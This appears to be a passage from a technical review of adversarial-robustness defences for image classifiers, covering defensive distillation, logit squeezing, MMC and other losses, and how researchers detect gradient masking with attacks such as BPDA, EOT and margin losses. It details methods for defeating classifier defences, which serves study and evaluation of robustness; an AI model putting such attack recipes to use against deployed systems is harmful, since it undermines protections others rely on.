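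Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, acknowledged that attackers could evade the original defence, partly because of gradient masking. Their variant keeps the temperature at 1. The defender runs the first network many times with randomly disabled neurons and measures how much its logits vary. When this variation is large, the labels used to train the second network assign some probability to an extra "outlier" class, so that it can reject unfamiliar inputs. On MNIST its accuracy was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an ordinary network. White-box and transfer attacks had similar success rates, which Papernot and McDaniel took as a sign that the variant masks gradients less. One of the white-box attacks could still evade it at certain settings, and they called their evaluation preliminary.

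### Why simple targeted attacks get through

An attacker may not need a new objective to break distillation. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, trained networks to tell two MNIST digits apart and distilled them at $T = 30$. FGSM mostly failed against these networks, but a targeted version succeeded. The targeted version is just as simple, but it lowers the cross-entropy of a chosen wrong class instead of raising that of the true class.

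Their explanation comes from the gradient with respect to the logits. For an untargeted attack, the derivative at the true class is $p_y - 1$, which approaches 0 as the network becomes certain of that class. For a targeted attack, the derivative at the target class $t$ is $p_t - 1$, which approaches −1, so the attack still has a gradient to follow.

The result surprised Katzir and Elovici, since with two classes, moving away from one means moving towards the other. Writing out the gradients shows what happened. With only two classes, the two attacks follow these directions:

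$$\text{untargeted: } p_t \,\nabla_x (z_t - z_y) \qquad \text{targeted: } p_y \,\nabla_x (z_t - z_y)$$

With two classes, the untargeted and targeted attack vectors point the same way and differ only in length. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic both attacks would make the same change to the image. In practice they differ because $p_t$ rounds to zero, which removes the untargeted gradient, while $p_y$ rounds to one and leaves the targeted gradient intact. With more than two classes, the targeted direction on a fully confident network is still $\nabla_x (z_t - z_y)$, the gradient of the multi-targeted loss. Targeted cross-entropy therefore behaves like a logit-based loss on exactly the networks where untargeted cross-entropy fails.

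This seems to contradict Carlini and Wagner, who found that an earlier targeted attack on cross-entropy failed against distilled networks because the gradients were zero. The difference probably comes from the software. A program that computes the probabilities before taking the logarithm rounds $p_t$ to zero and loses the gradient, while one that computes the cross-entropy directly from the logits keeps it. JSMA, another targeted attack, also fails. Katzir and Elovici attribute this to its search for pixels that lower the true class's probability, since that part of the gradient has vanished.

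Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, tested untargeted and targeted attacks on all ten classes with an iterated version of FGSM. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 6/255, distillation reduced the untargeted attack's success rate from 96.75% to 15.11%, while the targeted attack's rose from 68.16% to 73.07%.

Among untargeted attacks, distillation is highly effective only against those that use cross-entropy, although Katzir and Elovici's conclusion covered untargeted attacks as a whole. DeepFool, an untargeted attack, instead moves the image towards the nearest estimated class boundary. In Tuna and colleagues' tests with the same budgets, converted to Euclidean distance, it succeeded against distilled networks on 87.41% of MNIST images and every CIFAR-10 image.

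### Would blocking targeted attacks make a network untrainable?

Katzir and Elovici drew the much broader conclusion from the targeted gradient that a defender can block targeted attacks only by destroying the network's ability to learn. The numbering of classes is arbitrary, so a network must be able to learn any assignment of labels to images. To learn it in a reasonable time, the network needs a large loss gradient whenever its prediction disagrees with the label. A targeted attack computes the loss as if the target class were the correct label, which amounts to relabelling the image and starting to retrain, so it uses the same gradient that learning depends on.

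The argument is about whether a gradient exists, but a successful attack must also reach a wrong class within the perturbation budget. An adversarially trained network has usable gradients and can still resist attack. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues learned by gradient descent but still classified many images correctly under the multi-targeted attack. At most, the argument shows that a defender can't block targeted attacks by removing the gradient.

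Even this narrower claim is incomplete, because a network needs its training gradient only during training, and the defender can change the output layer afterwards. Distillation does this when it resets the temperature. If a service returns only the predicted label, its output has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Katzir and Elovici end their paper by recommending this approach of training the network first, then obstructing its ability to learn without reducing its accuracy.

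However, changing the output layer offers little protection against a white-box attacker, who has the weights and can restore the layer used in training or compute a loss on that layer's inputs. Because the network learned through those inputs, they normally have a gradient that the attacker can use. The trainability argument therefore helps explain why masking at the output is easy to undo, although it doesn't show that masking is impossible after training.

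### Saturating the last layer

Tuna and colleagues built a defence that removes both the targeted and the untargeted gradient. Before the softmax, they pass each logit through an S-shaped function, either the sigmoid, with outputs between 0 and 1, or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), with outputs between −1 and 1. As in distillation, the defender divides the logits by a high temperature during training but not afterwards.

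For tanh, the gradient of the loss through the logit of class $k$ has three factors:

$$(p_k - y_k)\,\big(1 - \tanh^2 z_k\big)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the class that the loss treats as correct and 0 for the others. A targeted attack keeps the first factor away from zero, which is how it gets past distillation. The new middle factor is close to zero whenever $z_k$ is far from zero in either direction, whatever class the attacker targets.

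Suppose a network trains at $T = 50$ and gives the true class a logit of 100. During training, tanh receives 100/50 = 2, where the curve still has some slope, so the network can learn. The defender then removes the temperature, and tanh receives 100. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 at inputs above about 9, so the middle factor, which is the slope of tanh, becomes zero and the gradient disappears. This is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can remove the targeted gradient from a trainable network.

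The table shows the success rates that Tuna and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, at the larger of their two budgets.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Distilled | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM, untargeted | 96.75% | 15.11% | 3.07% | 1.14% |
| Iterated FGSM, targeted | 68.16% | 73.07% | 0.6% | 0.29% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100% | 3.08% | 1.75% |
| DeepFool | 99.98% | 100% | 2.17% | 0.89% |

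Accuracy on unaltered images was 83.95% for the ordinary network, 82.37% with the sigmoid and 80.15% with tanh.

In these tests, the attacks failed when they went through the saturated layer. Tuna and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the architecture and weights but uses the model as it is. They report no attack on the values before the activation, and they don't say which layer's values their Carlini-Wagner loss used. They describe Square Attack as able to break defences that mask gradients, but report no results with it.

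An attacker could easily remove the added layer. Sigmoid and tanh are increasing functions, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest value after the activation, apart from ties caused by rounding. Deleting the activation leaves the predictions unchanged and gives the attacker ordinary logits, on which the margin loss has a normal gradient. For example, tanh turns logits of 100, −100 and −120 into 1, −1 and −1, where its slope rounds to zero, but the margin before tanh is 200 and its gradient is intact. Only an attack that uses the logits could show whether the network has become more robust.

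The FGSM results also suggest masking. Doubling the budget from 3/255 to 6/255 barely changed FGSM's success rate against the sigmoid network (4.07% and 4.04%). A larger budget should help an attack whose gradient carries useful information.

### Label smoothing, logit squeezing and logit pairing

Other defences train a network to be less confident. They have the opposite effect on the logits from distillation, so they don't make the gradient round to zero.

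Label smoothing is the simplest defence of this kind. Papernot and colleagues tried it as a substitute for distillation that needs less computation, with a target of 0.9 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. On MNIST, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) still succeeded 86% of the time against the network trained this way, compared with under 1% against their distilled network. They suggested that smoothed labels fail because they contain no information about which classes resemble each other.

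An experiment by Katzir and Elovici counts against that explanation. They trained a single network at a high temperature, without a teacher or soft labels, then reset the temperature to 1. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, its accuracy and resistance to attack matched those of a distilled network. The size of the logits explains both results, because training at a high temperature inflates the logits and label smoothing does not. Smoothing can still misdirect PGD through the imbalanced gradients that Ma and colleagues identified.

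Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed three related methods. Two of them add a penalty to the training loss for pairs of images with different logits:

$$\text{training loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } D\big(z(x), z(x')\big)$$

The function $D$ measures the distance between two sets of logits, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In adversarial logit pairing, $x'$ is an adversarial version of $x$, so the network should respond to both in the same way. In clean logit pairing, $x'$ is another training image picked at random, usually from a different class.

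Kannan and colleagues intended clean logit pairing only as a control experiment, and were surprised that it seemed to produce high robustness. They guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they tried logit squeezing, which drops the pairs and penalises large logits directly. Both methods take much less computation than adversarial training because neither requires generating adversarial examples.

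For *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own versions of these networks and attacked them with increasingly thorough PGD. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images with a budget of 0.3. The default attack takes 40 small steps, while the longer attack takes 200 steps, each almost two thirds of the budget.

| Training method | Default PGD, one start | Longer PGD, one start | Longer PGD, 10,000 starts |
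|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, the strongest attack reduced accuracy from 27.0% to 1.7% for the squeezed network and from 2.8% to zero for the network with clean pairing.

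Mosbach and colleagues attacked networks trained with these methods without needing a new loss. They plotted the cross-entropy around individual images and found that the training methods can create many local maxima, where PGD gets stuck. For some MNIST images, PGD reached a loss high enough to guarantee an error only from a good starting point. The gradient exists but leads to the wrong place, so the attacker has to search more widely. Estimating the gradient from queries didn't solve this problem. A single run of such an attack left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy.

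Kannan and colleagues made the most ambitious claim, for adversarial logit pairing. Against targeted attacks on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for their version of adversarial training. Their attacks took at most 10 steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the network Kannan and colleagues had released. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time.

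Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from different, unreleased networks. The released network was also trained differently from the way the original paper mainly recommends. According to Mosbach and colleagues, its ordinary classification loss used only unaltered images, rather than a mixture of unaltered and adversarial ones.

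Mosbach and colleagues tested that mixture on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Under their strongest attack, adding adversarial logit pairing raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5%. Training on adversarial images alone reached 16.3%. Adding the pairing to that method raised robust accuracy only to 16.5% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 41.2% to 37.0%.

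## Does training with a loss other than cross-entropy make a classifier robust?

Defensive distillation and logit squeezing keep cross-entropy as the main training loss. Other defenders have replaced it or added a second loss, hoping the network would learn weights that are harder to attack. Outside researchers retested three of these defences and reduced the robust accuracy of each on CIFAR-10 to below 5%, from the 31% to 57% their designers had reported.

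### The case for moving classes apart

The earlier layers of a classifier extract a list of numbers, called features, from an image $x$, and the last layer computes the logits from them. The features $g(x)$ are a point in a high-dimensional space, where images of the same class tend to cluster. An attack succeeds when it moves an image's features into another class's region. One possible defence is therefore to train the network to keep the clusters compact and far apart.

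Cross-entropy doesn't directly reward separation between the features of different classes, because it depends only on the differences between logits. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) argues that cross-entropy leaves the classes so close together that a tiny change to an image can move its features across a decision boundary.

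Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, object that cross-entropy spreads out the features of a single class. The loss reaches zero only when the gap between the logits is infinite, so a network can always lower it by moving the features further outwards. They connect this spread to an earlier theoretical result that a robust classifier needs far more training examples than a merely accurate one. Collecting new images is expensive, but they expected a loss that packs the features of each class tightly together to make up for some of the missing data, because it gives each existing image more neighbours with the same label.

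The argument leaves out how far an attacker can move an image's features. A proposition by Mustafa and colleagues assumes that no permitted change to an image moves its features by more than a distance $\lambda$. If the features of images from different classes always lie more than $2\lambda$ apart, the attacker cannot make the network confuse them. A loss computed on unaltered training images can increase the distance between classes, but it does not limit $\lambda$. If training doubles the distance between classes and also doubles how far each change to an image moves its features, the same adversarial examples still work.

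### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

Pang and colleagues replace cross-entropy with the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, or MMC. Before training, the defender assigns each class $y$ a fixed point in feature space, its centre $\mu_y$. The loss is half the squared distance from an image's features to the centre of its class:

$$L_{\text{MMC}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|g(x) - \mu_y\|^2$$

All centres lie at the same distance from the origin, 10 in the main experiments, and the angles between them are as large as possible. Three centres form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. For CIFAR-10, each of the ten centres is about 14.9 from every other centre. The trained network predicts the class with the nearest centre.

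Unlike cross-entropy, the MMC loss reaches zero at a specific point in feature space, the centre assigned to the image's class. Images of that class with a loss of $C$ have features on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{2C}$ around the centre, so the features get closer together as training lowers the loss.

On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer network trained with MMC classified 92.7% of unaltered images correctly, almost the same as with cross-entropy (92.9%). After 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 24.8%, compared with 3.6% for cross-entropy. A 110-layer network had a robust accuracy of 31.4% with MMC and 2.9% with cross-entropy. When Pang and colleagues placed the centres at random instead of spacing them evenly, the smaller network's robust accuracy fell to 18.4%.

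Tramèr and colleagues chose MMC as a representative of defences that replace cross-entropy. They first examined the logits, which the defence computes from the distances to the centres. The largest logit was near 0 and the others were near −200. This is roughly what we would expect if the logits are negative squared distances, because features that lie on their own centre are at a squared distance of about 222 from every other centre. A gap of 200 is well above the 103 at which the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, so gradient masking can occur in an MMC network in the same way as in a distilled one.

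Dividing the logits by a constant, which defeats distillation, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped cross-entropy and minimised the squared distance to the centre of a wrong class $t$:

$$\|g(x') - \mu_t\|^2$$

They tried every wrong class in turn, with a budget of 0.031, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

The positions of the centres may explain why rescaling was not enough. When the wrong classes have nearly equal probabilities, maximising cross-entropy pushes the features towards all nine wrong centres at once. The ten centres add up to zero, so these nine directions combine into one that leads from the true centre straight to the origin. The features must move 10 units in that direction before another class is equally near, but only 7.5 units if they move straight towards a single wrong centre.

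Croce and Hein found that cross-entropy attacks had almost no effect on the larger network, but targeted DLR broke it completely. Untargeted DLR, which aims at whichever rival class currently scores highest, left it with 0.49% accuracy. The attack loss has to include a rival class, but the attacker doesn't need to try all of them.

### Why MMC's own adaptive attack missed this

Pang and colleagues did adapt their attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues say the MMC paper contains no analysis of adaptive attacks. The 31.4% comes from PGD that maximised the MMC loss itself. That loss is the wrong objective for the attack, even though using a network's own training loss seems an obvious way to adapt the attack to the defence.

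Suppose the features start at the true centre $\mu_y$ and the attack moves them to $3\mu_y$, farther out in the same direction. The MMC loss rises from 0 to 200. But the features are now 20 units from the true centre and about 33 from all the others, so the network still predicts the true class. The loss measures only the distance from the true centre and ignores the distances from the other centres. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent.

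Pang and colleagues also ran a targeted PGD attack that minimised the distance to a wrong centre, the same loss that Tramèr and colleagues later used to break the defence. The smaller network kept 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps, apparently because the attack tried only one target class per image. An attack that fails with one target may succeed with another, and Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked with any of the nine wrong classes.

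A third objective compared the distance to the true class's centre with the distance to the strongest rival's centre, just as the margin compares two logits. Pang and colleagues used it only in the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful change. The average change it needed was 0.17 for the MMC network, 0.07 for the cross-entropy network and over 0.6 for the adversarially trained network. By this measure MMC was much closer to no defence than to adversarial training, although under PGD it had seemed about half as robust as adversarial training.

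Pang and colleagues had checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack by Uesato and colleagues that estimates gradients from queries. As they increased the number of samples per estimate from 128 to 8,192, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, close to the 36% under ten steps of PGD. They took this agreement as evidence of real robustness. But both attacks maximised the MMC loss, so the test showed only that the gradients of that loss were accurate.

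Some of MMC's benefits don't depend on an attack loss. With random noise added to the images, accuracy was 69.3% for MMC against 52.0% for cross-entropy, and with random rotations of up to 30 degrees it was 87.2% against 83.5%. The later attacks don't contradict these results, but resistance to random changes is a much weaker property than resistance to changes chosen by an attacker.

### Prototype conformity

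Mustafa and colleagues keep cross-entropy and add a prototype conformity loss. Each class has a prototype $w_y$, which works like an MMC centre except that the network learns its position during training. For an image with features $g$ and true class $y$ among $K$ classes, the added loss is

$$\|g - w_y\| - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq y}\Big(\|g - w_j\| + \|w_y - w_j\|\Big)$$

The first term decreases as the features approach the true class's prototype. The terms in the sum lower the loss as the features and that prototype move farther from the other prototypes.

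The defence applies this loss at three depths of the network, so that the classes are already separated well ahead of the last layer. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03, robust accuracy under PGD was 0.01% without the added loss, at most 13.56% with the loss at a single depth, and 27.2% with it at all three. Adding adversarial training raised it to 46.7%. In a separate test, the attack maximised the sum of both training losses instead of cross-entropy. The accuracy of the network trained without adversarial examples barely changed (27.09%).

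These PGD attacks took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so they can reach the full budget only if every step goes in the same direction. This leaves little room to correct an early mistake. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a released network with a reported robust accuracy of 32.32%. The table compares their results for this network and the larger MMC network.

| Attack | MMC | Prototype conformity |
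|---|---|---|
| None | 93.52% | 89.16% |
| As reported by the designers | 31.4% | 32.32% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 8.16% |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR | 0.49% | 4.54% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 0.00% | 1.13% |
| FAB | 0.00% | 0.71% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 33.91% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 0.28% |

The two defences had seemed robust for different reasons. Cross-entropy attacks failed almost completely against the MMC network, so whether an attack succeeded depended on its loss. Against the prototype network, cross-entropy attacks worked well once they had 100 steps and an adjustable step size, which suggests that the original attack's search was too weak.

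Square Attack, which uses only a network's output scores, left both networks with slightly higher accuracy than their designers had reported under attack. A defender who used it to check for masked gradients would therefore have found no sign of them.

### Codewords as targets

A defender can also change what the network learns to output. Ordinary training aims for a probability of one for the true class and zero for the rest. Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, instead gave each class a codeword, a list of 128 random numbers between −1 and 1. The network has 128 tanh outputs, and training minimises the mean squared error between them and the true class's codeword. The network predicts the class whose codeword is nearest to its outputs. The design resembles MMC with random centres.

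A secret key determines the codewords, but in the white-box tests the attacker knew them. Under untargeted PGD with a budget of 0.1, over three times the usual one, Saito and Roy measured 83.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.1% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps about 44% at the usual budget. Another result in Saito and Roy's paper casts doubt on the 83.9% figure. The basic iterative method, a simpler attack that resembles PGD without the random start, reduced accuracy to 39.0% with the same budget. It took ten steps of 0.05, whereas PGD took 40 steps of 0.01.

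The standard Carlini-Wagner attack produced the attacker's chosen class for only 36.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.6% of MNIST images, compared with 100% on ordinary networks. But the attack assumes that the highest output identifies the predicted class. When a network has 128 outputs for ten classes, raising the third output does not make the third class more likely, so the attack was optimising the wrong quantity.

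Saito and Roy recognised this and wrote an objective that fits the defence: the distance to the target class's codeword minus the distance to the nearest other codeword. The attack's success rate rose to 85.9% on CIFAR-10 and 71.5% on MNIST. They interpreted the remaining failures as robustness. But the Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget, and a large enough change can turn any image into one of the target class, so each failure means only that the search didn't find an adversarial example. The average size of the successful changes would be a better measure of robustness.

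They also trained networks with mean squared error but ordinary targets, and calculated an upper limit on how much each convolutional layer could magnify a difference between two inputs. These limits were up to three times smaller than with cross-entropy. This is relevant to the missing $\lambda$, since a network that magnifies differences less moves its features less when the input changes. But robustness depends only on the ratio of this movement to the gaps between classes, and those gaps may have shrunk as well, because the reward for enlarging a confident network's logits fades faster with mean squared error than with cross-entropy.

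No outside group appears to have retested codeword targets with an attack loss fitted to them, but Tramèr and colleagues tested a similar defence by Verma and Swami (2019), based on error-correcting codes. It gives each class a codeword of zeros and ones, trains a separate part of the system to predict each digit, and picks the class whose codeword is nearest to the predicted digits. A few wrong digits usually don't change which codeword is nearest, so an attacker should have to fool many parts of the system at once.

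Verma and Swami reported 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% with a budget of 0.5. The second figure cannot reflect real robustness. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.

Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code. Each classifier's output passed through a sigmoid, then a logarithm, then a softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy took another logarithm. As in the defence by Tuna and colleagues, the sigmoid's slope rounds to zero at large inputs. At very negative inputs its output rounds to zero, which has no finite logarithm. The gradient through this chain was useless, although the underlying classifiers had ordinary gradients.

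Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, restarted each attack five times, and counted an image as broken if any intermediate step fooled the network.

### Guided complement entropy

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, try to separate the classes through the probabilities of the wrong ones. Their loss rewards a network for dividing the remaining probability evenly, so that no wrong class stands out as a rival. If $q_j = p_j/(1 - p_y)$ is wrong class $j$'s share of the remaining probability, the loss is

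$$L_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{p_y^{\alpha}}{\ln(K-1)} \sum_{j \neq y} q_j \ln q_j$$

The paper prints this loss with an extra minus sign, which would reverse its effect. The version here matches the paper's description. It ranges from −1 to 0, and is close to −1 when the true class has nearly all the probability and the rest is spread evenly. The factor $p_y^{\alpha}$ weakens the loss while the network gives the true class a low probability, and encourages training to raise that probability. The attack tests used $\alpha = 1/3$.

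With ten classes and a true-class probability of 0.9, the loss is −0.97 if the other nine classes share the remaining 0.1 equally, and 0 if a single wrong class has all of it. Cross-entropy is 0.105 in both cases because it depends only on the true-class probability.

With this loss, the error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 7.99% to 7.18%. The table shows accuracy under attack with a budget of 0.04.

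| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | Guided complement entropy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 14.76% | 41.22% |
| Basic iterative method, 10 steps | 0.25% | 19.59% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.0% | 5.91% |

Most of the apparent gain in robustness disappears as the attack takes more steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0.8% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it reduced accuracy to 25.6%, which again shows only that the attack failed to find adversarial examples for the remaining images.

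Even the 5.91% may be too high. The formulas that Chen and colleagues give for FGSM and the basic iterative method use the training loss as the attack loss. Guided complement entropy would be a poor attack loss because, in the example above, an attacker can raise it from −0.97 to its maximum of 0 by giving one wrong class the whole remaining 0.1, while the network still assigns 90% to the true class. Label smoothing also evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes, which produces the imbalanced gradients that Ma and colleagues found. These gradients can mislead an untargeted attack even when it uses cross-entropy.

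No outside group appears to have tested guided complement entropy with a margin or multi-targeted loss either. Such a test could lower the robust accuracy measured with PGD by at most six percentage points. When Chen and colleagues used guided complement entropy in adversarial training, robust accuracy at the same budget rose only from 41.50% to 41.57%.

### Losses found by automated search

A defender can let a program search for a loss instead of designing one by hand. *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning* (Gonzalez and Miikkulainen, 2021) analyses one such method, TaylorGLO, which describes a loss as a third-order polynomial in the network's prediction and the correct label. Twelve numbers determine the polynomial, but four of them appear only in terms that don't contain the prediction, so they don't affect training.

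The search starts with random settings for these numbers. For each setting, the program briefly trains a network with the corresponding loss and measures its accuracy on images held back from training. An evolutionary algorithm then draws new settings near the most successful ones and repeats the process. To find robust losses, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen included accuracy under attack in each setting's score.

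They attribute the benefit to regularisation, because the evolved losses stop a network from becoming too confident in its predictions. They prove that TaylorGLO can represent label-smoothed versions of any loss it can represent. This is not encouraging for a defence, since the robustness that label smoothing seemed to add in the tests by Ma and colleagues vanished under a better attack.

TaylorGLO's robustness results come from FGSM, a one-step attack. Such results can greatly overstate robustness, as with guided complement entropy, where accuracy fell from 41.22% under FGSM to 5.91% under PGD. Using a one-step attack within the search creates a further problem, because a loss that merely misdirects a single gradient step scores as well as one that moves adversarial examples beyond the allowed perturbation. Scoring candidates with several attack losses and many steps would test the idea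 more fairly, but would take much more computation.

More recent work tends to judge new losses by stricter tests or to combine them with adversarial training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) compares training methods that enlarge the margins between classes, including one by Elsayed and colleagues, and describes AutoAttack as the standard benchmark for robustness. The MMC and prototype networks both fail that benchmark almost completely. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) proposes a loss for fast adversarial training, which saves time by generating its training examples with a weaker attack. The paper uses the convexity of cross-entropy in the logits to derive a quadratic upper bound on the adversarial training loss. Minimising this bound improved the robustness of existing fast methods. The new loss does not replace adversarial training, because the network still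 trains on adversarial examples.

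## How can masked gradients be told apart from real robustness?

A classifier may stay accurate under PGD either because it is robust or because its gradients are masked. To tell the two apart, researchers repair the gradient and attack again, or run several attacks and look for results that a working gradient would not produce.

### Three ways to break a gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which they divide into three kinds.

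Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of numerical errors or because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Stochastic gradients occur when a defence makes random choices at every query, so the gradient for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence feeds its output back into a network many times. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of these stages, and the product can become too small or too large to use.

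| Defence | Method | Gradient problem | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compress the image or rebuild it from clean patches | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects adversarial examples by their distance from neighbouring inputs | Shattered | 5% |
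| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with one from a generative network | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on images from PGD | None | 47% |
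| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on adversarial images from an earlier network | None | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count Defense-GAN as partially broken and the six defences above it as completely broken. They could not reduce the accuracy claimed for either form of adversarial training. The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the datasets and perturbation budgets differ. For example, the 15% for cascade training was measured at half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, at which ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% accuracy.

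### Repairing the gradient

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the image through the complete defence as usual, but replaces the troublesome step with a similar smooth function during backpropagation. Many defences clean up the image with some function $g$ before classifying it, and $g(x)$ looks much like $x$. The attacker can then pretend that $g$ has a derivative of 1:

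$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u L(u)\big|_{u = g(x)}$$

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32, so a pixel of 108 becomes 96. Rounding has a derivative of zero, so plain PGD doesn't change the pixel. With BPDA, the attacker computes the gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the original. If the derivative is positive, the pixel rises to 110, then 112, then 114. The defence now rounds it to 128, so changing the pixel by 6 has changed the classifier's input by 32.

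The smooth function must replace the original step only during backpropagation. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely and the attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective.

Thermometer encoding with ten levels writes a pixel value of 0.66 as 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% robust accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. The BPDA attack, which replaces each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp, reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The network had trained against the designers' weaker attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

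For stochastic gradients, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). The designers of random resizing and padding had tested their defence with an attack on a small fixed set of sizes and positions, which left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". EOT, which draws new sizes and positions at every step, reduced accuracy to 0%. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

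An attacker can bypass a long computation by searching among its possible results. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest match that a generative network can produce from a short code. Athalye and colleagues searched over the codes and found generated images that look like the original digit but fool the classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these images unchanged and have 0% accuracy. The real version alters them because its search for the closest match is imperfect. A further attack on it, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining 55% accuracy therefore comes more from the flaws in that search than from a robust classifier.

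Even with the randomness averaged out, the loss may have many small peaks where PGD gets stuck. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, average the gradient over $m$ nearby images:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(x + \eta_i)$$

Each $\eta_i$ is a small amount of random noise. EOT repeats the calculation at a single image, so it doesn't help if the network has no random components. Smoothing works on networks with or without random components, and an attacker can combine it with EOT.

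Eustratiadis and colleagues attacked six defences, including k-WTA, a design by Xiao and colleagues whose output jumps suddenly. On CIFAR-10, k-WTA kept 48.2% accuracy after 100 ordinary PGD steps, but 33.1% after only ten smoothed steps and 30.7% after 100. Smoothing reduced accuracy from 58.6% to 37.6% for a defence that adds correlated noise inside the network, but by less than 2.5 percentage points for two other noisy networks. The 30.7% for k-WTA is probably still too high, since Square Attack did much better against another network of this design.

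### Comparing attacks

A researcher needs some reason to suspect masking before designing a repair. Several tests that need little compute compare attacks whose order of strength is predictable. If the attack that should be stronger does worse, its search has gone wrong, but masking is still possible when the attacks rank as expected. Gomes (2022) ran such tests on 25 CIFAR-10 networks in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. The table shows accuracy for five of them, with a budget of 8/255 except where PGD had no limit. Gomes judged that all but the first mask their gradients.

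| Network | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD | PGD, no limit | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD images | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| Trained on FGSM images, budget 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Gradient clipping (limited weight updates) | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| Feature scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
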